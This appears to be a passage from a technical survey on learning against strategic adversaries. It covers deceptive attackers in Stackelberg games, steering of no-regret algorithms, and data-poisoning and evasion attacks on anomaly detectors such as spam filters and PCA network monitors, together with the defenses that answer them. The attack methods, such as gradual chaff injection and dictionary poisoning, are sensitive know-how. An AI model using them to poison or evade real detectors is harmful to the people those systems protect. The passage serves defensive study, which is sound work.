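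Nguyen, Sinha and He drop that assumption. In their model, one attacker lies while the defender is collecting data and then attacks its best target. The data also include honest attacks, because rangers usually can't tell one poacher's snares from another's and so fit a single $\lambda$ to all of them. The simulated defender tried five random schedules and saw 50 honest attacks under each, plus the liar's. In games with 40 targets, the liar pushed the estimate of $\lambda$ very low. The liar's gains and the defender's losses both grew quickly as the liar's share of the attacks rose. The liar had more influence when the honest attackers' choices were close to random. The liar in these simulations knew all the honest attacks in advance, so the results suggest only what a well-informed poacher could do.

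### Learning from attackers who look ahead

Much research still assumes that followers maximize their immediate payoff in every round. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025), a recent example, studies a leader facing several followers at once. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* relaxes the assumption by allowing responses that are only approximately best. A method that tolerates small deviations can still learn from an attacker who cares little about the future, because such an attacker won't sacrifice much to mislead anyone, though a patient one may be willing to sacrifice far more.

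Theorists had reason to doubt that a leader could learn anything useful from a patient, fully strategic follower. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) traces this doubt to a well-known result about sellers who adjust their prices to what buyers seem willing to pay. The paper finds that a leader in a repeated Stackelberg game can still do better by learning, even when there is no limit on how the follower may deceive it. The leader has to plan for the deception from the start, and the gain is in its average payoff over the possible follower types, so it may not do better against every type.

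*Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) limits how much the follower can manipulate. The follower knows the leader's learning rule and a private number that affects both sides' costs. The leader tries to estimate that number from the follower's behavior. The paper derives a minimum regret for a broad class of learning rules, and shows that a simple rule's regret grows at the same rate if the follower is approximately rational. In one case, manipulation helps the leader, because the leader's estimates were already biased and the follower's interference happened to push them toward the true value.

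## Steering a learning algorithm over many rounds

An attacker that knows the defender's learning algorithm can work out how each of its moves will change the defender's next response, then choose the sequence of moves that earns it the most overall. It does not have to keep acting as if it had different payoffs, as an attacker that misreports its type does.

Suppose the guard in the guard game stands each night at the target that has been attacked more often so far, or at A if the counts are tied. The attacker alternates between the targets, starting with B. The counts are tied before each attack on B, so the guard is at A, and B is one ahead before each attack on A, so the guard is at B. Every attack succeeds, so the attacker averages a payoff of 2 per night and the defender loses 1. A guard who never moved would have stopped half of these attacks.

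### Defenders that count past moves

*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies count-based defenders, which choose a response from the number of times the attacker has used each action and ignore the order. Its main example is follow-the-leader, which plays whatever would have earned the most against all the attacker's past moves. This rule makes sense if the attacker draws its moves from a fixed distribution. An attacker who knows that the defender assumes this can play one way for a while to mislead the defender, then switch to exploit its response.

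By their definition, an attacker that announces a mixed strategy and sticks to it is not deceiving anyone, even though its individual moves are random. The most it can earn per round in this way is its Stackelberg value $V$. (The attacker is now the leader, whereas in the patrol games the defender was.) The deception bonus is what the best sequence of moves earns on top of that over $T$ rounds:

$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u^a(a_t, b_t) \;-\; T\,V$$

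Here $b_t$ is the defender's response to the attacker's first $t-1$ moves. If the guard game has no vacation option, an attacker that hits A slightly less than half the time draws the guard to B and earns almost 3/2 per night. So $V$ is 3/2, and the bonus from alternating is 1/2 per night.

The bonus can grow with the number of rounds, $T$, even when no single payoff is large. In one of Ahmadi and colleagues' games, the defender tries to match the attacker's choice of $a$ or $b$. The defender gains 1 for a match and loses 1 for a mismatch, and the attacker gets the opposite. The defender also has a third action, $c$, which gives it a tiny gain and gives the attacker nothing. An attacker with an announced strategy earns 0. If the attacker instead plays $b, a, b, a$ and so on, a follow-the-leader defender starts with $a$ and then alternates between $b$ and $c$. The attacker wins 1 nearly every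 time the defender plays $b$, for a total of about $T/2$. There is no bonus if one of the defender's actions is always better for it than the rest, because the attacker can't change the defender's response.

Ahmadi and colleagues estimated the typical bonus against follow-the-leader by drawing payoffs at random between −1 and 1, with 500 games per setting. The average bonus was consistently low in games where the two sides' payoffs were unrelated and much larger in zero-sum games, where it also rose with the number of actions. In both kinds of game it grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. They conclude that deception tends to be very useful in competitive settings and of little use where both sides could gain. But the result for zero-sum games depends heavily on the defender being deterministic, since an attacker that knows exactly what the defender will do next can choose the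 best reply.

### What a no-regret defender concedes

Standard no-regret algorithms avoid this problem by choosing at random, with more weight on actions that have done well. Deng and colleagues asked how much an attacker can still earn against them. They proved that any no-regret defender, whatever its algorithm, concedes at least the attacker's Stackelberg value. Over $T$ rounds the attacker can secure

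$$(V-\varepsilon)\,T - o(T)$$

for any $\varepsilon$ above zero, where $o(T)$ is a term that grows more slowly than $T$.

The attacker can get this with a simple strategy. In the guard game, it hits A with probability 0.49 every night. The guard then expects to lose 0.49 per night at B and 0.51 at A, so each night at A adds 0.02 to its expected regret. A no-regret algorithm's average regret per night must approach zero, so the share of nights it spends at A must too. The attacker then gets about 1.47 per night. The guard has almost no regret per night, yet it loses about 0.49, nearly twice what it would lose by committing to cover A three quarters of the time. In other games, the attacker breaks ties in the same way, by changing its Stackelberg strategy slightly. The proof assumes that no defender action is matched or beaten in every case by another action or a mixture of others.

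Deng and colleagues also found three conditions under which the attacker can't average more than its Stackelberg value in the long run.

The first is that the game is constant-sum, meaning that the two payoffs always add up to the same number. A no-regret defender earns nearly as much as its best fixed action would have earned against the attacker's average behavior. Because the payoffs have a fixed sum, the attacker can earn at most the value it could get from an announced strategy, plus the defender's regret.

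A defender with no swap regret is also safe, whatever the game. Its swap regret is

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[u^d\big(a_t,\pi(b_t)\big)-u^d(a_t,b_t)\Big]$$

where $\pi$ replaces each of the defender's actions with some action, possibly the same one. Take all the rounds in which the defender played a given action, and average the attacker's moves over those rounds. If the defender has no swap regret, its action must be close to a best response to that average. The attacker therefore earned about as much as it would have by announcing the average as a mixed strategy, which can't be more than $V$.

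The attacker gains nothing extra if the defender has only two actions, because ordinary no-regret algorithms then have no swap regret either. Ordinary regret covers every replacement except exchanging the two actions, and the gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from always playing one and always playing the other. So a no-regret guard holds the attacker to 3/2 per night in the guard game, whereas the attacker got 2 per night against the guard who counted past attacks.

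The constant-sum result implies that a defender in a zero-sum game could remove almost all of the bonus measured in the random games by switching from follow-the-leader to a no-regret algorithm. The algorithm's regret limits what remains. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) shows how an attacker can force regret over $T$ rounds on the order of $1/\eta$ or $\eta T$, whichever is larger. The learning rate $\eta$ controls how strongly the algorithm reacts to past payoffs. With $\eta = 1/\sqrt{T}$, both terms are $\sqrt{T}$, so the regret over 10,000 rounds is on the order of 100, or 0.01 per round.

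### Living off an old lead

Outside these cases the attacker may do better. Many popular no-regret algorithms are mean-based, which means that they rarely play an action whose total payoff so far is well behind another's. Let $\sigma_i$ be what action $i$ would have earned up to now. An algorithm is $\gamma$-mean-based if

$$\sigma_i < \sigma_j - \gamma T \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Pr(\text{play } i) \le \gamma$$

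and it is mean-based if $\gamma$ shrinks toward zero as $T$ grows. Multiplicative weights, for example, plays action $i$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\eta\sigma_i}$. If $\eta$ is 0.1, an action that is 50 behind another is less than 1% as likely.

Deng and colleagues construct a game in which the attacker chooses a row and the defender a column. The defender's payoff comes first in each pair, and 0.02 stands for any small positive number.

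| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.02, 0 | −1, −2 | 0, −2 |
| Bottom | −1, 0 | 1, −2 | 0, 2 |

The attacker wants to play Bottom while the defender plays Right, but it can't profit from this if it announces its strategy. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the defender answers with Mid and the attacker gets −2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it averages 0 at best. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

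Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the defender always plays whichever action would have earned the highest total so far. The attacker plays Top for the first 500 rounds and Bottom for the last 500. The table shows what each of the defender's actions would have earned in total by certain rounds.

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | Defender's next choice | Attacker's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
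| 500 | 10 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 510 | 0 | −490 | 0 | Right | 0 |
| 1,000 | −490 | 0 | 0 | (game over) | about 980 |

The attacker earns nothing in the first half, but its play leaves Mid with a very low cumulative payoff. When the attacker switches to Bottom, Left loses its small lead within ten rounds and the defender moves to Right. Mid would now earn 1 per round, but it would need 490 rounds to make up its deficit, while the attacker earns 2 per round. The attacker's average over the whole game is close to 1. A true mean-based algorithm switches actions more gradually, but Deng and colleagues show that the fraction of the game spent in these transitions approaches zero as the game gets longer. The attacker's total is $T - o(T)$, and the same plan works against any mean-based algorithm.

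The defender ends with almost no ordinary regret, because it has earned about 0 and would have earned no more by playing Mid or Right throughout. Durmann and Kleber (2026), in *Mean-based algorithms*, prove this for mean-based algorithms in general and argue that such defenders are better described as predictable than as exploitable. The defender does no worse than it would against an attacker that mixed Top and Bottom equally. But its swap regret is about 490, because it would have earned that much by playing Mid whenever it played Right.

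In other games, steering hurts the defender. Durmann and Kleber describe an auctioneer who keeps prices low until a bidder's algorithm learns to bid aggressively, then raises them. The algorithm keeps bidding because bidding was profitable earlier. According to the survey *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a seller who faces a mean-based buyer can eventually take everything the buyer would have gained from trading.

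This kind of steering works only when the attacker's and defender's interests partly overlap. In a zero-sum game, any gain the attacker made above the game's value would count as regret for the defender, and the algorithm keeps regret small. Here the attacker gains 980, but the defender's best fixed action would have earned the defender nothing, so the defender cannot detect the steering from ordinary regret.

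### The defender's state as a point on a map

Deng and colleagues treat the attacker's planning problem as navigation. A mean-based defender's next move depends only on the differences between its actions' running totals. With three actions, two numbers describe its state, such as how far Left and Mid are each ahead of Right. These numbers give the defender's position on a map with three regions, one for each action that could be in the lead. Each round of Top moves the state by $(0.02, -1)$, and each round of Bottom moves it by $(-1, 1)$.

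The attacker plans to move the state from $(0,0)$ to $(10,-500)$, then to $(0,-490)$ and finally to $(-490, 0)$. The last stretch crosses the region where the defender plays Right, and the game ends just as the state reaches the border with Mid. The attacker spends the first half of the game moving the state away from that border so that it has a long way to travel back.

In general, a plan consists of stages. In stage $i$ the attacker plays the mixed strategy $\alpha_i$ for a share $t_i$ of the rounds, while the state stays in the region where the defender plays $b_i$. The attacker's average payoff is

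$$U = \sum_i t_i\, u^a(\alpha_i, b_i)$$

The best possible $U$ is also the most that an attacker with a plan fixed in advance can guarantee against every mean-based algorithm. Deng and colleagues show that stages within one region can be merged into one, so the attacker needs to consider only paths that turn only at borders. The attacker can also repeat a profitable loop if the loop ends at its starting point or farther out in the same direction. They conjecture that, if the defender has $N$ actions, the best plan is either a path of at most $N$ stages from the origin or a repeated loop of at most $N$ stages, but they leave open how to find it.

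### How hard the planning is

Planning is easy in small games. Ahmadi and colleagues give an exact method for any count-based defender. This includes a defender that uses multiplicative weights, because its running totals depend only on how often the attacker has made each move. The method builds a table of the best payoff for every combination of counts. With two attacker actions and 1,000 rounds, the table needs at most about a million entries.

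The table grows quickly with the number of attacker actions, and the best plan can be long and irregular. Ahmadi and colleagues describe a game in which the attacker profits only by inducing one particular response from a follow-the-leader defender. The defender gives that response only when the scores of all its other actions cancel out exactly. In a version with five attacker actions and scores based on the primes 11, 13, 17 and 19, reaching that point takes 12,901 rounds.

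They also prove that planning against follow-the-leader is NP-hard, even in zero-sum games. It is still NP-hard if the attacker accepts any constant fraction of the best total, or a shortfall that grows like $T^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ below 1. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove a similar result for mean-based defenders in games that are not zero-sum. Unless P = NP, no fast method can always come within a certain fixed amount per round of the best plan. Earlier work had shown this for multiplicative weights when the attacker could only plan fixed actions, and they show that it still holds when the attacker can randomize.

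The proof encodes a known hard problem as a game: picking as many points as possible from a network without picking two that are connected. The attacker earns a reward by first "activating" a point and later "harvesting" it, and some of the defender's actions act as alarms that reduce the reward if two active points are connected. A near-optimal plan would therefore reveal a large set of unconnected points.

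Against a no-regret defender in a zero-sum game, by contrast, the attacker gains little from planning ahead. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis point out that the attacker can simply play its best response to the defender's current probabilities in every round. This always earns at least the game's value, and no plan can beat that value by more than the defender's regret. Ahmadi and colleagues' hardness result for zero-sum games is consistent with this because it concerns follow-the-leader, which does not keep regret small.

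These hardness results give a defender little protection. They concern the worst cases among games with many actions, and an attacker doesn't need the best plan to do damage. It may not even need to know the exact algorithm. Ahmadi and colleagues consider an attacker who knows only that the defender uses one of several count-based rules, each based on the last $m$ moves. For each rule, the attacker prepares a sequence of $2m$ moves that would do well against it. It then tries all the sequences and gradually favors those that earn more, as if they were slot machines with unknown odds. With $F$ possible rules, its total payoff is at least half of the best possible, minus an amount on the order of $\sqrt{FmT} + m$. The method requires a "blank" move that gives both sides nothing, which the attacker repeats to clear the defender's memory.

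### Keeping a separate record for each action

The switch from Top to Bottom would not have worked against a defender with no swap regret. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* explains that such a defender judges each action by the rounds in which it played that action. When it moves from Left to Right, it has almost no record of playing Right. It soon finds that Mid would have earned 1 in each of the new rounds, so it switches to Mid. The attacker then gets −2 per round instead of 2.

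The survey describes a standard way to build such an algorithm. A defender with $k$ actions runs $k$ copies of an ordinary no-regret algorithm and makes each copy responsible for one action. In every round, each copy $a$ recommends a mixed strategy $\tilde\alpha_a$. The defender then finds probabilities $\alpha$ that satisfy

$$\alpha_b = \sum_a \alpha_a\,\tilde\alpha_a(b) \quad \text{for every action } b$$

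so that the chance of playing an action equals the chance of following the copy responsible for it. Each copy learns from the round's payoffs in proportion to its share $\alpha_a$. If every copy has an average regret of at most $r$, the defender's average swap regret is at most $kr$.

This makes learning slower. The survey's bound on average regret after $n$ rounds is $2h\sqrt{\ln k/n}$ for an ordinary algorithm, where $h$ is the largest payoff. For swap regret, the best version of the construction gives $2h\sqrt{k \ln k/n}$. The defender therefore needs $k$ times as many rounds for the same guarantee, or 100 times as many if it has 100 actions. It also has to update all the copies and solve for $\alpha$ in every round.

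Even a small amount of swap regret can be valuable to an attacker. In another of the survey's examples, the defender chooses between two actions, and the wrong one lowers its payoff by only 0.01 but gives the attacker 1. The attacker's Stackelberg value is 0, because a defender that best-responds never chooses the wrong action. A defender with an average swap regret of 0.005 could be choosing it half the time, which would give the attacker 0.5 per round. The protection holds in the long run, but it may take a very long time to arrive if mistakes barely reduce the defender's payoff.

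A defender with private information, such as a bidder who knows an item's value to them, needs a stronger guarantee than no swap regret. According to *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026), an algorithm from 2022 needed exponential time, and the first efficient general-purpose one appeared in 2025. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) offers a much simpler efficient algorithm for choices described by $d$ numbers. With this algorithm, the total for one of the stronger kinds of regret grows like $d\sqrt{T}$. Computation is becoming less of an obstacle, but the slower learning remains.

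### Several defenders at once

An attacker that faces several learners instead of one may no longer get its Stackelberg value, as D'Andrea (2022) shows in *Playing Against No-Regret Players*. In one example, two defenders each gain 1 if they choose the same one of two options, and the attacker gains 1 only if they both choose the second. If their algorithms settle on the first, neither defender has any regret and the attacker gets nothing. D'Andrea proves a weaker guarantee for the attacker when the defenders have no swap regret. It can still secure the payoff it would get if they coordinated in the way that was worst for it, among the ways that leave them with no swap regret.

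Having several defenders can also help the attacker. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, consider sellers whose pricing algorithms all operate on one company's marketplace. Even if every seller has no swap regret, the company may gain by changing its behavior over time, because the sellers randomize separately and can't coordinate their responses. The paper gives algorithms that together remove this advantage without shared randomness or knowledge of the company's payoffs. But the sellers have to compute a Nash equilibrium among themselves in every round, which is generally intractable. Collina and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions about computation, no fast method can provide the same protection in all games.

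### When it pays to accept swap regret

A defender with no swap regret limits what the attacker gains from steering, but may not earn as much as it could. In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) ask whether two players who both use no-swap-regret algorithms would want to keep them. They find that in almost every game where no pair of fixed actions is an equilibrium, at least one player would do significantly better by switching to its Stackelberg strategy. Zero-sum games are the main exception.

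In the guard game, each side gains if it alone stops learning. When both use no-swap-regret algorithms, they average their Nash payoffs, −1/2 for the defender and 3/4 for the attacker. The defender gets nearly −1/4 if only it stops learning and commits to its schedule, and the attacker gets nearly 3/2 if only it stops. Brown and colleagues also show that, in some games, a player whose opponent has no swap regret never does worse, and may do better, by using an algorithm with only an ordinary no-regret guarantee.

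Protection from steering can also make a defender easier to study. An attacker that doesn't know the defender's payoffs has to discover its own Stackelberg strategy by trying actions and watching the responses. Brown and colleagues construct games where this takes a number of rounds polynomial in the number of attacker actions if the defender has no swap regret, but exponential against a particular mean-based algorithm. The mean-based defender reacts slowly because it responds to its whole history. An informed attacker can exploit that delay, but an uninformed one has to make each new test long enough to outweigh everything before it. If the history has to double for each test, 20 tests make it about a million times as long.

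Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025), in *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, look for the best algorithm a defender can commit to. The defender knows its own payoffs and the probability of each possible attacker type. The attacker knows its own type, sees the algorithm and plans its best sequence of moves. They prove that an algorithm with no swap regret can be strictly worse for the defender than another no-regret algorithm, even when there is only one possible attacker type.

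The game with Left, Mid and Right shows how this can happen. The attacker can average at most 0 against a defender with no swap regret, and the attacker's best strategies give the defender at most 0.02. Suppose the defender instead commits to the following schedule for every 100 rounds.

| Rounds | Attacker plays | Defender plays | Defender's total | Attacker's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Top | Left | 0.68 | 0 |
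| 32 | Bottom | Mid | 32 | −64 |
| 34 | Bottom | Right | 0 | 68 |

If the attacker departs from the schedule, the defender switches permanently to a no-swap-regret algorithm. The attacker averages 0.04 by cooperating and 0 otherwise, so in a long game it cooperates. The defender earns about 33 per 100 rounds. It has no ordinary regret, because its best fixed action, Mid, would have earned only 32. But it knowingly accepts swap regret by playing Right in 34 rounds when Mid would have earned it more. Those rounds of Right give the attacker a reason to accept the rounds of Mid. This arrangement is impossible in a zero-sum game, because one side's gain is the other's loss.

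When there are several attacker types, the defender offers each type its own long-run outcome, much as in the policies for lying attackers in security games. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that a set of offers works if each outcome leaves the defender without ordinary regret, each type likes its own offer at least as much as any other, and each type gets at least its Stackelberg value. These conditions are linear, so the defender can find the best offers in polynomial time. The resulting algorithm keeps its no-regret guarantee even against an attacker whose type is not on the defender's list. But the higher payoff depends on the list being accurate and on the attacker understanding the offer and planning far ahead.

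A defender might do better still by giving up the no-regret guarantee as well. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show how to compute a nearly optimal algorithm of this kind quickly if either the game or the list of types is small. When both are large, it is NP-hard even to decide whether any algorithm could limit every type to a given payoff.

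## Corrupting the data an online detector learns from

Many defenders, such as network monitors, detect unusual data rather than choose among a few actions with known payoffs. A monitor keeps an estimate of what normal traffic looks like, flags whatever is far from it, and updates the estimate as new data arrive. An attacker who supplies some of those data can shift the estimate gradually until the monitor accepts something it would have flagged at the start.

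Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, study the simplest detector of this kind, which is common in computer security. It keeps the mean $c$ of the data points it has not flagged, and flags any new point farther than a fixed distance $r$ from $c$. The attacker knows the algorithm and the current mean, and can add points but can't change or delete old ones. Knowing the mean is a realistic assumption, since anyone who can watch the same traffic can compute nearly the same mean.

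Suppose the detector checks the length of requests to a web server. The mean is 500 bytes, the radius is 100, and the attacker wants to send a harmful request of 800 bytes. The mean must first rise to 700, a drift of two radii. Sending 700-byte requests right away doesn't move the mean, because the detector flags them and doesn't learn from them. The attacker does best to send the longest request that will pass, which is 600 bytes at first and slightly more each time the mean moves.

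### How many points it takes

If the new mean gives a point $x$ the weight $1/m$, it moves to

$$c' = c + \frac{1}{m}(x - c)$$

An accepted point is at most $r$ away, so it moves the mean by at most $r/m$.

If the detector keeps all its data, $m$ grows. Starting from $n$ honest points, the $k$-th attack point moves the mean by $r/(n+k)$. After $i$ attack points, the drift measured in radii is

$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{1}{n+k} \le \ln\Big(1+\frac{i}{n}\Big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad i \ge n\,(e^{D}-1)$$

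If the detector instead gives every new point the same weight $1/n$, so that old data gradually lose influence, each attack point moves the mean by $r/n$. The drift is then $D = i/n$, and the attacker needs only $nD$ points. The table compares the two cases for $n = 1{,}000$.

| Drift needed, in radii | Attack points if the detector keeps old data | Attack points if it forgets them |
|---|---|---|
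| 0.18 | about 200 | 180 |
| 2 | about 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 5 | about 147,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 | about 22 million | 10,000 |

Nelson and Joseph had found the exponential growth in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov added a much less reassuring result for detectors that forget old data. Keeping all the data protects the mean by making it hard for anyone to move, including honest users whose habits change. Most designers choose online learning because they want the detector to follow such changes. The first row also shows that a long memory hardly helps if the harmful request is already close to normal.

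Kloft and Laskov tried a cleverer way of forgetting, in which each new point replaces its nearest neighbor. In their simulations, the drift still grew in proportion to the number of attack points, even though these lie close together and might be expected to mostly replace each other. For data with many dimensions, the drift grew faster than under simple forgetting. In a test with 250 real web requests and 20 known exploits, the attacker had to overwrite only 2% to 35% of the training points.

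### When honest data push back

So far the attacker has supplied all the new data. Suppose instead that each new point comes from the attacker with probability $\nu$ and from an honest user otherwise. An attack point moves the mean forward by $1/n$ of a radius. Honest points still average 500 bytes, so each one pulls the mean back by $1/n$ of the drift so far. The expected drift therefore changes by

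$$\frac{1}{n}\big[\nu - (1-\nu)D\big]$$

per point. It stops growing when the two terms are equal, which gives the limit

$$D \le \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

An attacker who sends 10% of the requests can raise the detector's mean by at most a ninth of a radius, from 500 to 511 bytes, however long the attack lasts. To raise it to 700 bytes, the attacker would have to send two thirds of all requests. Making the detector forget old requests more slowly delays the drift but doesn't change this limit.

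The formula assumes that the detector learns from every honest point. In practice it discards the ones it flags. As the mean rises, short honest requests begin to fall outside the radius, and the pull back toward 500 weakens. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a limit $\alpha$ on the share of honest points that the detector may flag. If the share exceeds $\alpha$, the defender restores an earlier, safe mean. The expected drift is then at most

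$$\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\nu$ at 10% and $\alpha$ at 0.5%, this is 0.117 radii instead of 0.111.

A limit on false alarms can stop the drift even if the attacker sends nearly all the data. If honest lengths are symmetric around 500 bytes, half are 500 or less. Once the detector's mean passes 600, it flags all of those, so any limit below 50% stops the attack long before 700. But the defender has to know which flagged requests are honest. Kloft and Laskov measured false alarms on held-out normal traffic, and suggest storing new data for perhaps 24 hours before learning from it. An attacker who only wants to stop the detector from adapting could also push it over the limit on purpose.

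They tested these formulas on ten days of web traffic from a German research institute. For the 20 exploits, the mean had to move only 0.06 to 0.18 radii, so the formulas predicted that the attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. In simulations of the exploit with the 15.2% threshold, the attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. For the exploit with the 5.5% threshold, it succeeded with 6% and failed with 4.5%. The formulas predict the threshold well, but how much protection it gives depends on the site. Sending 5% of the requests to a very popular website would be expensive, while a single computer might be enough for a quiet one.

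A defender can try to keep $\nu$ low by limiting how much each source contributes to training. With 1,000 senders, if none may supply more than 0.1% of the data, the attacker needs 55 accounts to supply 5.5% of it. The limit works only if accounts are hard to get, and someone who controls a network of hijacked computers may have thousands.

### Testing each message before learning from it

The dictionary attack on SpamBayes changes word counts instead of a mean. Nelson and colleagues tested it on a public collection of 92,189 messages, built around mail from the energy company Enron. Their most effective realistic version replaced the dictionary with the 90,000 most common words in Usenet discussion groups, which include slang and misspellings. When attack messages containing these words made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

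They also tested a focused attack, which aims to block one particular message. For example, a company competing for a contract could send the customer spam that contains its rivals' names and products. Once the filter has trained on this spam, the rivals' bids look like spam too. In a test with 20 target messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of a target's words and sent 300 messages into a mailbox of 5,000 changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

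Their main defense, Reject On Negative Impact, measures the effect of each message before the filter learns from it. The defender draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages from existing mail, trains a small filter with and without the new message, and compares the number of mistakes. The defender repeats this five times and averages the results. Adding a dictionary message made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, while adding an ordinary spam message made it misjudge at most 4.4 more. With a threshold between these numbers, the defense rejected every dictionary message and none of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test.

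The same defense could not tell focused attacks from ordinary spam, because a focused attack harms a message that has not arrived yet and so is not in the test set. The defense also judges messages one at a time, so a spammer who knew the threshold could split the dictionary across many messages, each no more harmful than ordinary spam. The spammer would have to send far more messages to do this.

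A second defense readjusted the filter's cutoffs between legitimate, unsure and spam after each retraining, on the theory that a dictionary attack raises the scores of all messages together. With this defense, the filter never put legitimate mail in the spam category, but even a 1% attack made it label almost all spam as unsure.

It isn't clear how often spammers have tried this. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, reproduces several real emails that look like such attacks. They advertise nothing, and most are full of rare words.

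Another common screen removes outliers before training. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, show how to estimate the most damage that a broad family of attacks could do to a defender who uses this screen. Their method also produces an attack that comes close to the estimate, so defenders can find out in advance how much protection the screen gives on their own data. But if the screen learns what counts as an outlier from the same stream, the attacker can poison the screen too, as with the running mean.

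### Hiding a flood in noisy traffic

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, poisoned a more elaborate detector, which monitors a whole network for denial-of-service attacks, where someone floods a target with traffic. The detector measures the traffic on every link at regular intervals. Links tend to get busy at the same times, so a few patterns account for most of the variation. The detector finds these patterns with a standard technique, principal component analysis (PCA). It treats variation along them as normal and raises an alarm when there is too much other variation. A flood usually stands out because it affects an unusual combination of links.

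The attacker sends extra traffic, or chaff, along the route of the planned flood while the detector is training. The chaff has to be irregular because PCA finds the patterns that vary most. If the traffic on that route varies enough, the detector learns it as one of its normal patterns, and little of the flood falls outside those patterns to trigger an alarm.

The experiments used six months of records from Abilene, an American research network with 12 nodes. In the main test Nelson describes, the detector trained on one week of traffic and then faced simulated floods on each of 144 routes in every five-minute period of the next week. Without chaff, it missed 3.67% of the floods. One attacker could see only the traffic entering the network at one node, and added more chaff when that traffic was heavy. This attacker raised the miss rate to 28% by increasing average traffic on the affected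 links by 10%. An attacker who could see every link raised it to 38% with the same increase in traffic, and to over 90% with a much larger one. Nelson considers an attacker who can see every link unrealistic and thinks that adding 30% more traffic would probably attract attention.

A patient attacker can avoid such a conspicuous jump with the Boiling Frog attack, adding slightly more chaff each week as the detector retrains. Earlier chaff has already widened what the detector classifies as normal, so the detector is less likely to reject the next increase. Rubinstein and colleagues report that chaff that raised traffic by 5% from week to week gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. Slower growth is harder to notice but takes many more weeks.

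One defense uses robust statistics, which a minority of the data can't move very far. The median is the best-known example. Suppose honest request lengths follow a bell curve around 500 bytes with a standard deviation of 20. An attacker who supplies 10% of the data, all of it above the median, moves the median to the 55.6th percentile of the honest data, about 3 bytes higher. The same attacker could move the running mean by 11 bytes. If honest lengths were spread evenly between 400 and 600 bytes, however, the median would also move by 11 bytes. The median protects best when honest data are tightly clustered, and it gives no protection once the attacker supplies more than half of the data.

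*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) applied this idea to the network detector. PCA chooses patterns by their variance, which a few extreme values can inflate. Antidote instead uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median, and sets the alarm threshold in a similar way. Nelson found that it detected floods about as well as the original on clean data. With 10% chaff, the original became much worse and Antidote only slightly worse. But the chaff was designed to increase variance, which Antidote doesn't measure, so the result is weaker evidence about an attacker who designs chaff to shift medians.

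### When the defender sees only the results of its own choices

A website that chooses which advertisement to show finds out whether people click on that ad, but not whether they would have clicked on another. This is a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a learner finds out how good an option is only by trying it. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, ask what happens when an attacker can fake some of the results. In one form of click fraud, a program repeatedly runs searches that bring up a competitor's ad and never clicks on it, so the ad seems unpopular.

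Standard methods are easy to fool because they rely heavily on early results. One of them shows all the ads in turn and permanently drops any that does clearly worse than another. Over $T$ rounds, the attacker can get the best ad dropped by faking only on the order of $\log T$ early results. The website then loses money in every later round, even if the attacker has stopped.

Lykouris and colleagues measure the attacker's budget by how much it changes the results. If option $a$ would have paid $r_S^t(a)$ in round $t$ and the attacker changes this to $r^t(a)$, the total corruption $C$ satisfies

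$$\sum_t \max_a \big|r^t(a)-r_S^t(a)\big| \le C$$

Their algorithm runs several copies of the standard method, called layers, and picks one at random in each round, choosing some much less often than others. A layer used in one round out of 100 receives only about a hundredth of the corruption, so an attacker with $C = 100$ can fake about one of its results. The frequently used layers learn quickly but are easy to mislead, so they must also drop any option dropped by the rarely used layers, which learn more slowly but are more reliable.

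With $K$ options, where option $a$ pays $\Delta(a)$ less than the best on average, the algorithm's regret is at most on the order of

$$\sum_{a\neq a^*} \frac{K\,C\log(KT/\delta)+\log T}{\Delta(a)}\,\log(KT/\delta)$$

with probability $1-\delta$, where $a^*$ is the best option. The bound grows in proportion to $C$, and the defender doesn't need to know $C$ in advance. Lykouris and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid this linear growth if it performs nearly as well as possible on clean data.

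Each faked result can still raise the bound a lot. For two ads whose click rates differ by two percentage points, the bound multiplies $C$ by 100, not counting the logarithmic factors. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) gives an improved method that can tolerate a significant amount of corruption with almost no drop in performance. But if the attacker fakes a fixed share of results forever, $C$ grows as fast as $T$, and a bound proportional to $C$ no longer guarantees that the average loss will shrink.

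The algorithm must choose ads at random so that the attacker, who may know all past results and the current probabilities, doesn't know which ad will appear next. If the algorithm's choices were predictable, the attacker could save its budget for the rounds in which the best ad was about to appear.

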